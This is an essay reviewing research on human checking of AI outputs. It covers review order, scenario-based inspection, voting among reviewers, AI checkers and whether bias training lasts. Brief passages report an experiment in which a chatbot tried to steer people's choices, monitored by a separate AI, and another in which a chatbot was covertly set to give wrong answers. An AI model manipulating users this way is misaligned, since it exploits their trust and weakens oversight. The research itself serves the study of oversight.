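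Rahman and colleagues looked for the same effect in practice, using 330,343 sets of code changes from 182 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if a later bug fix changed it. The share of files with hidden bugs rose only from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. The measure is crude, since it counts more than half of all files as buggy, and files late in the alphabet may differ from early ones in other ways. Still, the small rise suggests that reordering files would prevent fewer bugs than the experiment implies.

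The number of files in a change seems to matter too. Each additional file cut the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, and at that rate, going from two files to twelve would cut them by about 60%. A team that lets a coding assistant change a dozen files at once could ask it for smaller changes, or have the review tool put the riskiest files first and show which ones nobody has opened.

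In the same data, files that received more comments were no less likely to be part of a later bug fix. Reviewers may comment more on difficult files, which would hide any benefit. Either way, an audit record full of comments or ticked boxes shows a manager only that someone was active.

Seeing something first doesn't always distort a review. *First Come First Served* describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers saw a colleague's comment about one bug before they started. The comment didn't make them look for similar bugs at the expense of other kinds. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes another experiment, in which reviewers who read the test code before the main code found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the main code. This improvement is attractive because it requires no extra reading.

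### Requiring alternatives and assigning dissent

A procedure can require reviewers to "consider the opposite" every time, instead of relying on them to remember it from a course. Once they have written down two explanations, they have to ask which one the evidence fits better, not just whether it fits the first.

Auditing closely resembles output review. Fasolo and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Kennedy in which people playing auditors wrote an argument against someone else's sales forecast before they judged it. They also cite work by Nagtegaal and colleagues in which considering the opposite corrected anchoring in performance evaluations. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, and it may also explain why the Greek teachers stayed too close to an AI's harsh grade.

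Another way to provide alternatives is to show several options together. In a hiring experiment by Bohnet and colleagues, also in the review, recruiters who compared candidates side by side focused more on individual performance and less on gender than those who saw one candidate at a time. An AI system could produce two answers to the same question for a reviewer to compare. Any disagreement would show the reviewer where to look for a mistake, since at least one answer must be wrong. But the comparison could also make the reviewer more confident in a mistake that both answers share.

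Requiring reviewers to object to every output causes more problems the more accurate the AI is. If it is right 95% of the time, nineteen of every twenty objections will be to a correct output. Reviewers may come to believe some of these objections and reject good work, or they may learn to write meaningless ones. Either risk is a reason to require objections only where an error would have serious consequences or the AI has a poor record.

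Devil's advocacy assigns one person the job of objecting. In a meeting about whether to release an AI model, an engineer with doubts may keep quiet because the boss or the rest of the team wants to go ahead. If the engineer's job is to argue against the release, objecting carries no social penalty. The group also hears the case against the release even if everybody favours it. But the others know the advocate is playing a part, so they can listen politely without taking the argument seriously.

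Experiments on group decisions, starting with work by Charles Schwenk and Richard Cosier in 1980, give devil's advocacy some support. They mostly deal with forecasts and business strategy, where a group discusses a plan at length. That is more like a release decision than like checking one output after another. The wider evidence on groups is also thin, since only two of the 100 experiments Fasolo and colleagues found were about group decisions. Another disadvantage for routine output review is that the method needs a second person.

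### Giving reviewers different things to look for

Two people who review the same output in the same way will often catch the same errors, but they may catch more between them if each has a different task. Software engineers began testing this idea in the 1990s. Their experiments are still some of the most relevant evidence for output review, because the participants had to find real faults in finished documents.

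Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested it on 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Teams of three inspected descriptions of what software should do. The description of a water-level monitor had 42 known faults, and the description of a car's cruise control had 26. The faults had arisen naturally. Each person read alone for up to two hours, then the team met to compile a list of faults.

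Some teams had only a description of the types of fault to guide their reading. Others also had a checklist with questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the remaining teams, each person had a different "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions and the third for missing or ambiguous ones.

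Professionals found 38% of the faults with scenarios and 21% with the other two methods combined. The published team results give separate averages for those two methods of about 25% for reading without guidance and 16% for the checklist. Professionals using scenarios therefore found about 50% more faults than those reading without guidance, while those using the checklist found fewer. Students averaged about 51% with scenarios, 37% without guidance and 33% with the checklist. Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are too general and that the checklist doesn't tell people how to answer them.

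These numbers are uncertain because each average for professionals comes from only four inspections. Teams that began with scenarios also kept them for the second document, so an unusually good team could have counted twice in the scenarios' favour. The researchers recorded false alarms but didn't include them in the four measures they analysed, so the experiment shows a higher catch rate but not what happened to the false rejection rate.

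Perspective-based reading is a related method in which each reviewer takes the point of view of someone who will use the document. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, by Basili, Green and colleagues, reports a trial with NASA software developers in which one person read as a tester, one as a designer and one as a user. The tester had to write a test for each requirement, asking whether there was enough information to do so and whether another requirement would call for a contradictory result. A reviewer can easily read past a vague requirement, but having to write a test for it makes the vagueness harder to miss.

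The developers first reviewed documents in their usual way. Two days later they learned one of the three perspectives and used it on different documents. The researchers had planted errors in both sets. They then simulated teams by combining the error lists of three people who had worked alone. The table shows the average share of errors these teams found. The *p*-value is roughly the probability of seeing an advantage this large if the new method made no difference.

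| Run and type of document | Usual method | Perspective-based reading | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 pilot, general software | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994 pilot, NASA software | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995, general software | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA software | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The simulated teams did better with perspectives in every case, though barely in one. Individuals also improved in the 1995 test on general software, from 24.6% to 32.1%, so the benefit didn't come only from dividing up the work. But everyone used the usual method first and the new one second. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that practice could account for some of the improvement, and their analysis can't separate its effect from that of the new method.

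Later experiments disagree. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used materials from the original scenario experiment and found no evidence that scenarios helped. They describe difficulties applying the materials in a setting with different cultures and skills. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, pooled the available experiments. On requirements documents, teams using perspectives did better than teams with no guidance but worse than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, which is a reason to discount the more impressive results. But *An internally replicated quasi-experimental comparison of checklist and perspective-based reading* reports three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, in which perspectives worked better than checklists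 for reviewing code.

The most defensible conclusion is that telling reviewers what to look for usually works better than telling them nothing, and that the format matters less. This fits the finding by Braz and colleagues that asking reviewers to focus on security worked as well as asking them and also giving them a checklist. For AI outputs, a team could have one person check every factual claim against its source while another looks for missing information. The risk is that some faults will fall outside everyone's assignment. Porter and Votta estimated that their three scenarios covered only about half the faults that the checklist did. However, Basili and colleagues report that in the original experiment, people using scenarios were no worse at detecting faults outside their assigned class.

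Team meetings didn't improve detection in these experiments. In their meetings, the professionals found an average of 5.0% of the faults for the first time but dropped 6.7% that someone had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked people out of real faults, or that people forgot what they had seen. Lanubile and Visaggio also found that meetings didn't improve detection, though they disagreed with Porter and Votta about scenarios. A team checking AI outputs may do just as well to merge its members' lists without a discussion.

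## The case for combining judgments and changing the reviewer's conditions

Merging reviewers' lists without a meeting treats each person's judgment as one unreliable measurement among several. The third view starts from the same idea. On this view, any single reviewer will keep missing errors regardless of the courses they take or the forms they fill in, so effort should go into the arrangements around the reviewer. These include more independent judgments, outputs that are easier to check, rewards for catching errors, or an AI that takes over part of the review. None of these requires reviewers to become less biased, but each relies on its own assumption.

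### Three reviewers instead of one

The selective reviewer from the earlier example catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct outputs, and the AI is right 75% of the time. Three such reviewers could judge each output separately, with the team rejecting it if at least two object. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly two catch an error is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance that all three do is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the team catches 64.8% of errors. The same calculation for correct outputs gives a false rejection rate of 10.4%, so accuracy rises to 0.75 × 0.896 + 0.25 × 0.648 = 83.4%.

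The team could also choose a different rule. The table uses the earlier penalties of ten points for a missed error and one for a wrong rejection.

| Rule | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy | Cost per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 20% | 75% | 115 |
| Reject if at least two of three object | 64.8% | 10.4% | 83.4% | 96 |
| Reject if anyone objects | 93.6% | 48.8% | 61.8% | 53 |
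| Reject only if all three object | 21.6% | 0.8% | 79.8% | 197 |

Majority voting improves both rates at once, which a single reviewer can't do by becoming more or less suspicious. Rejecting an output whenever any reviewer objects is the least accurate rule, but its errors do the least harm overall, so it might suit a search for dangerous faults before a release. It would work poorly for draft emails, because the team would throw out almost half the good ones.

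These costs leave out the reviewers' time, which triples. A team can save some of that time by using the third reviewer only when the first two disagree. In this example they disagree on 36% of outputs, so the team reaches the same majority decisions with an average of 2.36 reviews per output instead of three.

The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, but they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are easy, so that each reviewer catches 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall. A majority vote catches 97.2% of the easy errors but only 21.6% of the hard ones, or 59.4% overall, slightly fewer than one reviewer working alone. Voting amplifies whatever most reviewers would do, and most miss a hard error. Accuracy still reaches about 82%, but only because the team wrongly rejects fewer good outputs.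 The split is realistic, since participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught most of the typos but missed most of the errors involving the emissions rules.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, shows the size of this loss. People working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 75.6% of the time, but voting raised participants' accuracy by only about a third of that possible gain, to 70.5%. The shortfall was smaller among people who had AI help while diagnosing, and their remaining errors were less alike.

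AI help could also have the opposite effect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, notes that shared errors make pooled judgments worse and describes AI as a new kind of social influence, a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. Output review seems especially exposed to shared errors because all the reviewers look at the same AI answer. If that answer is wrong but convincing, it will probably mislead more than one of them.

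### Keeping the human's judgment separate from the AI's

One remedy is to count the AI's answer as a vote and hide it from the people reviewing the case. *Beyond AI advice* tests one such rule, the hybrid confirmation tree. One person answers without seeing the AI's answer. If the two answers match, that answer stands. If they differ, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 recorded decisions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. The tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides.

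However, the tree caught fewer of the AI's errors. Its accuracy was 10.4 percentage points higher than that of people with AI advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy improved because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The losses again came from shared errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tiebreaker sided with that person only 47% of the time, whereas people who answered on their own before seeing wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time.

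By these figures, in 100 cases the tree avoids about eight wrong rejections and lets through nearly three more AI errors, so it is the worse choice if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a wrong rejection. It also takes a lot of work when the task is long, because someone has to do the task without the AI. For short judgments, it is a sensible way to use scarce experts. Ties arose in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so a junior reviewer could go first and leave the disagreements to a senior one. Weak performers whose ties went to a strong performer were 17 points more accurate than weak performers who received AI advice.

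Pooling doesn't have to mean counting votes, and researchers have also recalibrated and averaged intelligence analysts' probability estimates by statistical methods.

### Making errors cheaper to check

Adding reviewers does little if none of them checks properly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept a wrong answer have often chosen not to check it, because checking seemed to take more effort than it was worth. If so, training people about bias addresses the wrong cause, and making checking easier would be more useful.

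In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Explanations helped only when checking them took clearly less effort than doing the task. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no reliable difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes it reduced overreliance, because following a coloured line takes much less effort than solving a 50-by-50 maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. In an exploratory test, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

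Many AI explanations are slow to check, like the written directions in the maze study. A coding assistant's three paragraphs on why its change is safe take about as long to assess as the change itself. A test that the reviewer can run, or a link from each claim in a summary to the clause that supports it, is more like the highlighted route, which was easy to check. But the researchers designed the maze explanations so that every wrong answer had a visible fault. A real AI may misread a clause and link to it in support of a wrong answer, and the easy check would then reassure the reviewer.

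Reward, as well as effort, can affect how much people rely on an AI's suggestions. In the fourth study, participants relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* had no such effect, perhaps because only the most accurate tenth of participants received it, or because money can't help people who don't know the rules they are supposed to apply.

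### Rewards and feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested payment and feedback together. They gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and an optional chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of its answers "cognitive surrender". In their third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The other group received no bonuses or feedback.

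Among people who consulted the chatbot, rewards and feedback raised the share of wrong answers they overrode (the catch rate) from 20.0% to 42.3%. The share of correct answers they followed also rose, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so the false rejection rate fell from 12.4% to 7.8%. People had therefore become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, these rates give an accuracy of about 71% without rewards and feedback and about 80% with them, compared with 75% for accepting every answer.

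People who were paid and corrected after every answer still followed the chatbot most of the time when it was wrong. Among those who used it at least twice, accuracy was 44 points higher on puzzles where it was right than on those where it was wrong. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Part of the improvement came from people trying harder in general, since the rewarded group also did much better on a puzzle they did without the chatbot.

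The distinction between money and feedback matters in practice because an employer can pay for accuracy only if somebody knows the right answer, and in ordinary review nobody does at the time. The exercise proposed earlier for overseers under the AI Act, which places known errors among real outputs, would solve this problem, but it would have to be a permanent part of the job.

Time pressure has the opposite effect. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit cut frequent chatbot users' accuracy from 20.4% to 12.1% on the puzzles the chatbot got wrong. All three experiments used short puzzles. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw says that these tasks demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but don't fully capture how people use AI. Professionals who are accountable for their mistakes may behave differently.

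### When a human check gives false assurance

If reviewers miss most errors even under good conditions, requiring a human check could do harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. According to Green, the policies therefore give a false sense of security. Agencies adopt faulty systems because they expect a person to catch the mistakes, and that person takes the blame for any that are missed.

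Even a weak check removes some errors, so the argument depends on whether the promise of a check changes which systems agencies adopt. Suppose an agency would refuse a system that is wrong more than 5% of the time, but accepts one that is wrong 10% of the time because an official will review each decision. If the official catches 40% of the errors, 6% of decisions are still wrong, and more if the official also overturns correct ones. The public would have been better off if the agency had not relied on the review.

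Green proposes moving the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. This would force someone to measure how often reviewers catch errors before the agency relies on them, though it wouldn't make the reviewers themselves any better.

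A large body of experiments supports Green's doubts about adding a human. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination did better than the human alone by 0.46 when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

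Two tasks from one of those experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, so they are now best treated as historical evidence. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find and code the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, it finds that humans working with AI gain 0.53 over humans alone. They lose 0.35 against the better of the human or the AI alone, though only 171 results included the AI working alone.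 More capable AI has evidently not eliminated that loss. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the systems in it are probably well behind current ones.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation between studies, but it suggests an alternative to having a person recheck everything. In clinical notes, for instance, software could compare drug doses with the prescription while the clinician looks for anything missing from the history. However, both meta-analyses measure average performance, and a reviewer who lowers the average may still be worth having if they catch the dangerous errors.

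### Handing the review to another AI

The boldest version of the third view has an AI do the judging, and academic peer review is a favourable test of it. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) took 124 draft papers that had gone through a Harvard service that pays experts for constructive reports. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts and asked another company's model, GPT-5.5, to compare Claude's reviews with the 134 human ones. They report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs. Former journal editors who judged a sample without knowing which was which also preferred the AI reviews. The AI reviews contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

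Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models think alike, so one may favour another's work, and that editors who haven't studied a paper closely can't judge a review's scientific depth. King and Worthington partly anticipated the first objection by using models from different companies and by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the preference. Li adds that no study has tested AI reviews in ordinary publishing, where authors have to answer every point, and fears that authors would face thirty minor criticisms at a time. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also considers the method flawed.

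Li's conclusion that authors generally prefer human reviews is harder to accept, because Li cites a survey in which authors preferred the AI's reviews in more categories. In that survey, conducted at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, authors also complained of the AI's nitpicking and weak judgment of the big picture.

For output review, the main limitation is that a preferred review may not find the error. A report can be clear, thorough and mostly correct and still miss the mistake that invalidates the paper. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) takes a more relevant approach by using a benchmark of 100 planted errors, on the grounds that people who rely on AI reviewers need to know what they catch. Li thinks that planted errors have little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences, but concedes that spotting errors is a strength of AI. The concession matters more here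 than the objection because output review consists largely of spotting errors.

An AI can also assist the reviewer without replacing them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate AI that monitored conversations in which a chatbot tried to steer people's choices. In an experiment with 150 people, warnings at the moment of manipulation cut compliance with the steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Participants hardly ever flagged the manipulation themselves, so the warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at noticing manipulation. This result doesn't show whether warnings also made people less likely to follow good advice.

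With a good AI checker, the human still has to decide whether to trust an AI that is usually right, but the remaining errors are rarer and probably harder to see. Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs. From 100 outputs, 25 of them wrong, it passes about 74, of which only 2.5 are wrong. Someone who reviews the passed outputs again will reduce accuracy unless their catch rate is more than 28 times their false rejection rate, and the selective reviewer's is only three times. The checker also rejects about 26 outputs, of which 22.5 are wrong. Accepting all of those rejections would be more accurate than having the selective reviewer judge them.

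The checker may also share blind spots with the system it checks, especially if one company trained both. Errors in those blind spots would then pass with two approvals instead of one. People may adapt to the checker, too. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns that authors concentrate on whatever a review tool rewards and neglect other improvements, such as better theory.

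Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can improve papers but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor. An editor who uses AI reviews, or a manager who approves an AI checker, needs to know how often the AI fails. Having people recheck a random sample would be a poor way to find out, because in 100 outputs that the checker had passed, the selective reviewer would raise about 21 objections, only two of which would identify real errors. Planting known errors would give a better estimate, provided they resemble those the AI makes.

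## How long bias training lasts and whether it carries over

Bias training has to keep working after it ends, but nobody can see whether a reviewer still looks for contrary evidence two months after a course. People drift away from procedures too, but a team can see whether reviewers still fill in a checklist. The case for training depends on reviewers continuing to look for contrary evidence, and doing so on AI outputs as well as on the exercises they practised.

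### Measuring what remains

Retention can be written as a fraction:

retention = (bias before − bias at follow-up) / (bias before − bias just after)

Suppose a test scores bias from 0 to 100, and a group averages 60 before training, 30 just after it and 40 two months later. Training lowered the average by 30 points, and two months later it is still 20 points below where it started, so retention is 20/30, or 67%. If the average had returned to 60, retention would be zero.

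*Debiasing Decisions* reports figures from two experiments. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, paid for them and chose six biases that it thought affected every kind of intelligence analysis. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than one's peers) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behavior by their character and neglecting their situation). The second covered anchoring, representativeness and social projection (assuming that other people think and feel as one does).

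In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people from Pittsburgh to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video. The first game was the one that Sellier and colleagues later gave to business students, and the second followed the same pattern of decisions, feedback and practice. The videos defined the biases, acted them out and suggested remedies, but were not interactive. Participants took one version of a bias test before the training, another right after it and a third online weeks later. In the first experiment, 243 people completed the laboratory session and 196 completed the follow-up eight weeks later. In the second, 238 completed the laboratory session and 192 completed the follow-up twelve weeks later.

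| Experiment | Training | Bias reduction just after | Bias reduction at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (8 weeks) | Game | 46.25% | 34.76% | 75% |
| 1 (8 weeks) | Video | 18.60% | 20.10% | 108% |
| 2 (12 weeks) | Game | 31.94% | 23.57% | 74% |
| 2 (12 weeks) | Video | 25.70% | 19.20% | 75% |

The retention column is the later reduction divided by the earlier one. It is approximate because about a fifth of the participants dropped out before the follow-up.

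About three quarters of the training's effect remained after two or three months, which is better than sceptics might expect. But the fraction retained can mislead by itself. The first video's effect didn't fade at all, although it was small to begin with. After eight weeks, the reduction in bias was 20% for people who had watched the video and 35% for those who had played the game. An employer choosing between courses should compare the reductions at follow-up.

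A single follow-up also can't show how much of the effect lasts beyond it. If the effect of the first game kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, the 75% that remained after eight weeks would fall to 56% after sixteen and about 15% after a year. If forgetting slowed down, as it often does, much more would remain. The class that Bishop and colleagues studied still made a difference after 16 months, but it lasted a semester, far longer than the game.

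### Which effects lasted

The averages combine effects that faded at different rates. For confirmation bias, which matters most to someone checking AI outputs, the first game's effect fell from 1.09 standard deviations just after training to 0.58 eight weeks later. For the bias blind spot, it barely fell, from 0.98 to 0.89. Players still admitted that they were as biased as other people, but they had lost much of their improvement at testing a hypothesis. Admitting to bias may make a reviewer more willing to accept help, but it isn't enough to find an error in a contract summary.

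Knowledge of the biases faded faster than the training's effect on behaviour. The researchers also tested whether people could recognise each bias and tell it from the others, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the video raised the average score from 35 to 69, but eight weeks later it had dropped to 51, so people kept about 45% of the gain. The game raised the average from 36 to 59, and it then fell to 48, so people kept about 54% of the gain. Just after training, people who had watched the video were better at naming biases than people who had played the game, but they were more biased. A company that chose between the two courses by quizzing its reviewers on definitions would therefore pick the less effective one.

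The first experiment also included a modest test of transfer. The researchers measured confirmation bias with six types of problem, and the game taught only three of them. Just after training, players had improved by about as much on the untaught types (0.79 standard deviations) as on the taught ones (0.78). Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.65 on the untaught types and 0.24 on the taught ones, though the difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for scores before training.

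The researchers take this as evidence that the training generalises, and it is encouraging that the benefit extended beyond the practised problems. But a skill shouldn't last longer on problems that nobody practised, so something besides the training may have contributed, most likely the test itself.

### Practice with the test

Everyone in both *Debiasing Decisions* experiments got either the game or the video, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Any improvement that had another cause would count as an effect of training. For example, people taking a bias test for the third time may have scored better because they had worked out what kind of trick to expect.

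Some evidence suggests that practice with a bias test can improve people's scores on it. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which some participants watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, those participants were less biased than just after watching it. They improved less than participants who played the training games, so practice can't explain all of the games' effect.

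It can still distort retention. In the invented example, bias went from 60 to 30 and then to 40. Suppose an untrained group that took the same tests scored 60, 60 and 55. At follow-up, the trained group would be 15 points less biased than the untrained group, not 20, and retention would be 15/30, or 50%, instead of 67%. A fair calculation compares trained and untrained people at each point in time, so the 75% in the table may be too high.

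### Little evidence of transfer

Korteling and colleagues searched for every study that had tested whether debiasing lasts or carries over. Of the 52 articles they screened, they kept 12, all of which measured bias two to twelve weeks after the training. Eleven of the 12 tested games or videos, and most found that the games still had an effect at follow-up. But these eleven largely covered the same biases with similar tasks, and some replicated others, so they are much weaker evidence than eleven independent studies would be.

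Only one of the 12, the field test by Sellier and colleagues, met the review's strict standard for transfer. Participants had to behave differently in a realistic situation unlike the training, without knowing that anyone was testing them. The reviewers excluded six articles that had tested only "near transfer", such as answering new questions of a familiar kind. For a developer, near transfer would be doing well on another quiz about hypothesis testing, while far transfer would be thinking, during ordinary work, to try the input that breaks a coding assistant's new function.

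Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that debiasing substantially helps people make better decisions in real life. Their review doesn't show that debiasing fails to help, because it found only one experiment on transfer, and the result was positive. Showing that training doesn't transfer would take several large experiments in which trained people did no better on realistic tasks, with results precise enough to rule out a useful effect.

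Small experiments could not settle the question. An experiment would need nearly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one among the business students (72% wrong choices versus 59%). With 50 in each, it would miss the effect about seven times out of ten.

The reviewers lean towards pessimism. They think biases arise from how the brain's networks process information and from habits of thought that helped our ancestors survive, and they suspect that training teaches a "trick" for one kind of task without changing the underlying tendency. But part of their argument misreads the 19% in the field test. That figure is the relative fall in wrong choices, as their results section correctly reports, but their discussion treats it as the share of students who showed transfer and calls it low. Many of the other students would have chosen correctly without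 training, so they had no error to prevent.

Even if bias training teaches only a trick, that might be enough for output review. A reviewer who had learned only to look for a case that would prove the AI wrong would still be a better reviewer, even if they remained biased about politics or their colleagues. But they might not recognise that they should use the trick when reviewing an AI output.

However, the lack of evidence is itself a problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on training. A hospital that trains its clinicians and then removes a second check is assuming that the training will carry over to their work, which hardly anyone has measured.

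### Teaching people to recognise the occasion

In one of the 12 studies, *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) tried to solve the problem of recognition directly. They drew on research in which people discover a principle for themselves by comparing cases that look different. In one such experiment on negotiation, management students who had compared cases were nearly three times as likely to use the principle in actual bargaining as students who had only read the cases.

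Aczel and colleagues randomly assigned 154 Hungarian university students to two training groups of 50 and an untrained group of 54. The three-hour training covered ten biases. For half of the biases, students only heard a presentation with examples and advice. For the other half, they also compared stories to find what they had in common, recalled times when they had made the same mistake, and planned how to avoid it. The biases taught by presentation alone in one group were taught with the added exercises in the other.

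Four weeks later, the students improved reliably only on a combined score for four statistical biases. One of these is ignoring how small a sample is, as when a reviewer trusts an AI after five good answers. Students who had compared cases scored higher than the untrained group, but not significantly higher than those who had heard the presentation. The researchers found no significant improvement from either method on framing, anchoring, sunk costs, outcome bias or overconfidence.

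This result is disappointing for three hours of fairly intensive teaching, but it doesn't show that the training wore off. The researchers tested nobody straight after the course, so we can't tell whether the students learned to resist anchoring and then forgot, or never learned. Each test also had only one question per bias, which makes small improvements hard to detect.

The students' own reports were more positive. Among those who had compared cases about the statistical biases, 58% said the training had since changed at least one of their everyday decisions, compared with 32% of those who had only heard about these biases. Korteling and colleagues reasonably do not count this as transfer, because people who have just spent three hours on a course have a motive to think it helped.

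An earlier experiment that Aczel and colleagues describe hints that transfer may fade sooner than the skill. People learned that large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples from one of two subject areas, and then took tests in both. They did equally well in both at first, but two weeks later they did better in the area they had studied. If the same is true of bias training, follow-up tests that use familiar puzzles will overstate how long it helps reviewers in their work. That would favour training reviewers on the outputs they will see, even though the training would lose some of the generality that makes it attractive.

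### Repeating the course

If training fades, an employer can repeat it. A one-hour game every two months would take six hours a year, which is still little time compared with adding a step to every review.

It is less clear whether repeating the training would work. Of the experiments that Korteling and colleagues summarise, two by Clegg and colleagues favour repetition most. In both, people played a game either once or twice, with a gap of one to two weeks. In the first, playing twice made no difference straight afterwards, but it left people less prone to confirmation bias eight weeks later. It didn't help with the other two biases. In the second, the advantage of playing twice again appeared only at the follow-up, after twelve weeks. Bessarabova and colleagues found that repetition had an immediate advantage in reducing the bias blind spot, but this had disappeared after eight weeks. Veinott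 and colleagues found no benefit from a second round. Korteling and colleagues count three of four studies in favour of repetition, although they summarise six that compared playing once with playing twice.

Repeating a session within two weeks is also different from giving a refresher months later. *Boosting debiasing* tested both on 120 adults, with two training sessions in a week and a third two months afterwards. The training used three classic puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer too quickly that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. Most participants solved the problems correctly after the first session. People can evidently learn such puzzles fast, but each puzzle has a specific trap that the training can point out, whereas an AI's plausible misreading of a contract may have nothing in common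 with its previous one.

Research on misinformation offers some indirect support for refreshers. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* that booster sessions aimed at people's memory of the original training prolonged its protection. If forgetting is also the main problem for bias training, a short reminder of the exercises might work almost as well as repeating them. However, spotting a manipulative headline is a narrower task than checking the full range of AI outputs.

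### Physicians who had studied AI

The trials closest to output review involve physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The course included practice in critically evaluating AI output, though it was not bias training in the sense used so far.

In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 AI-trained physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians were offered error-free recommendations, while the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. Three other physicians scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group they were marking.

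Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

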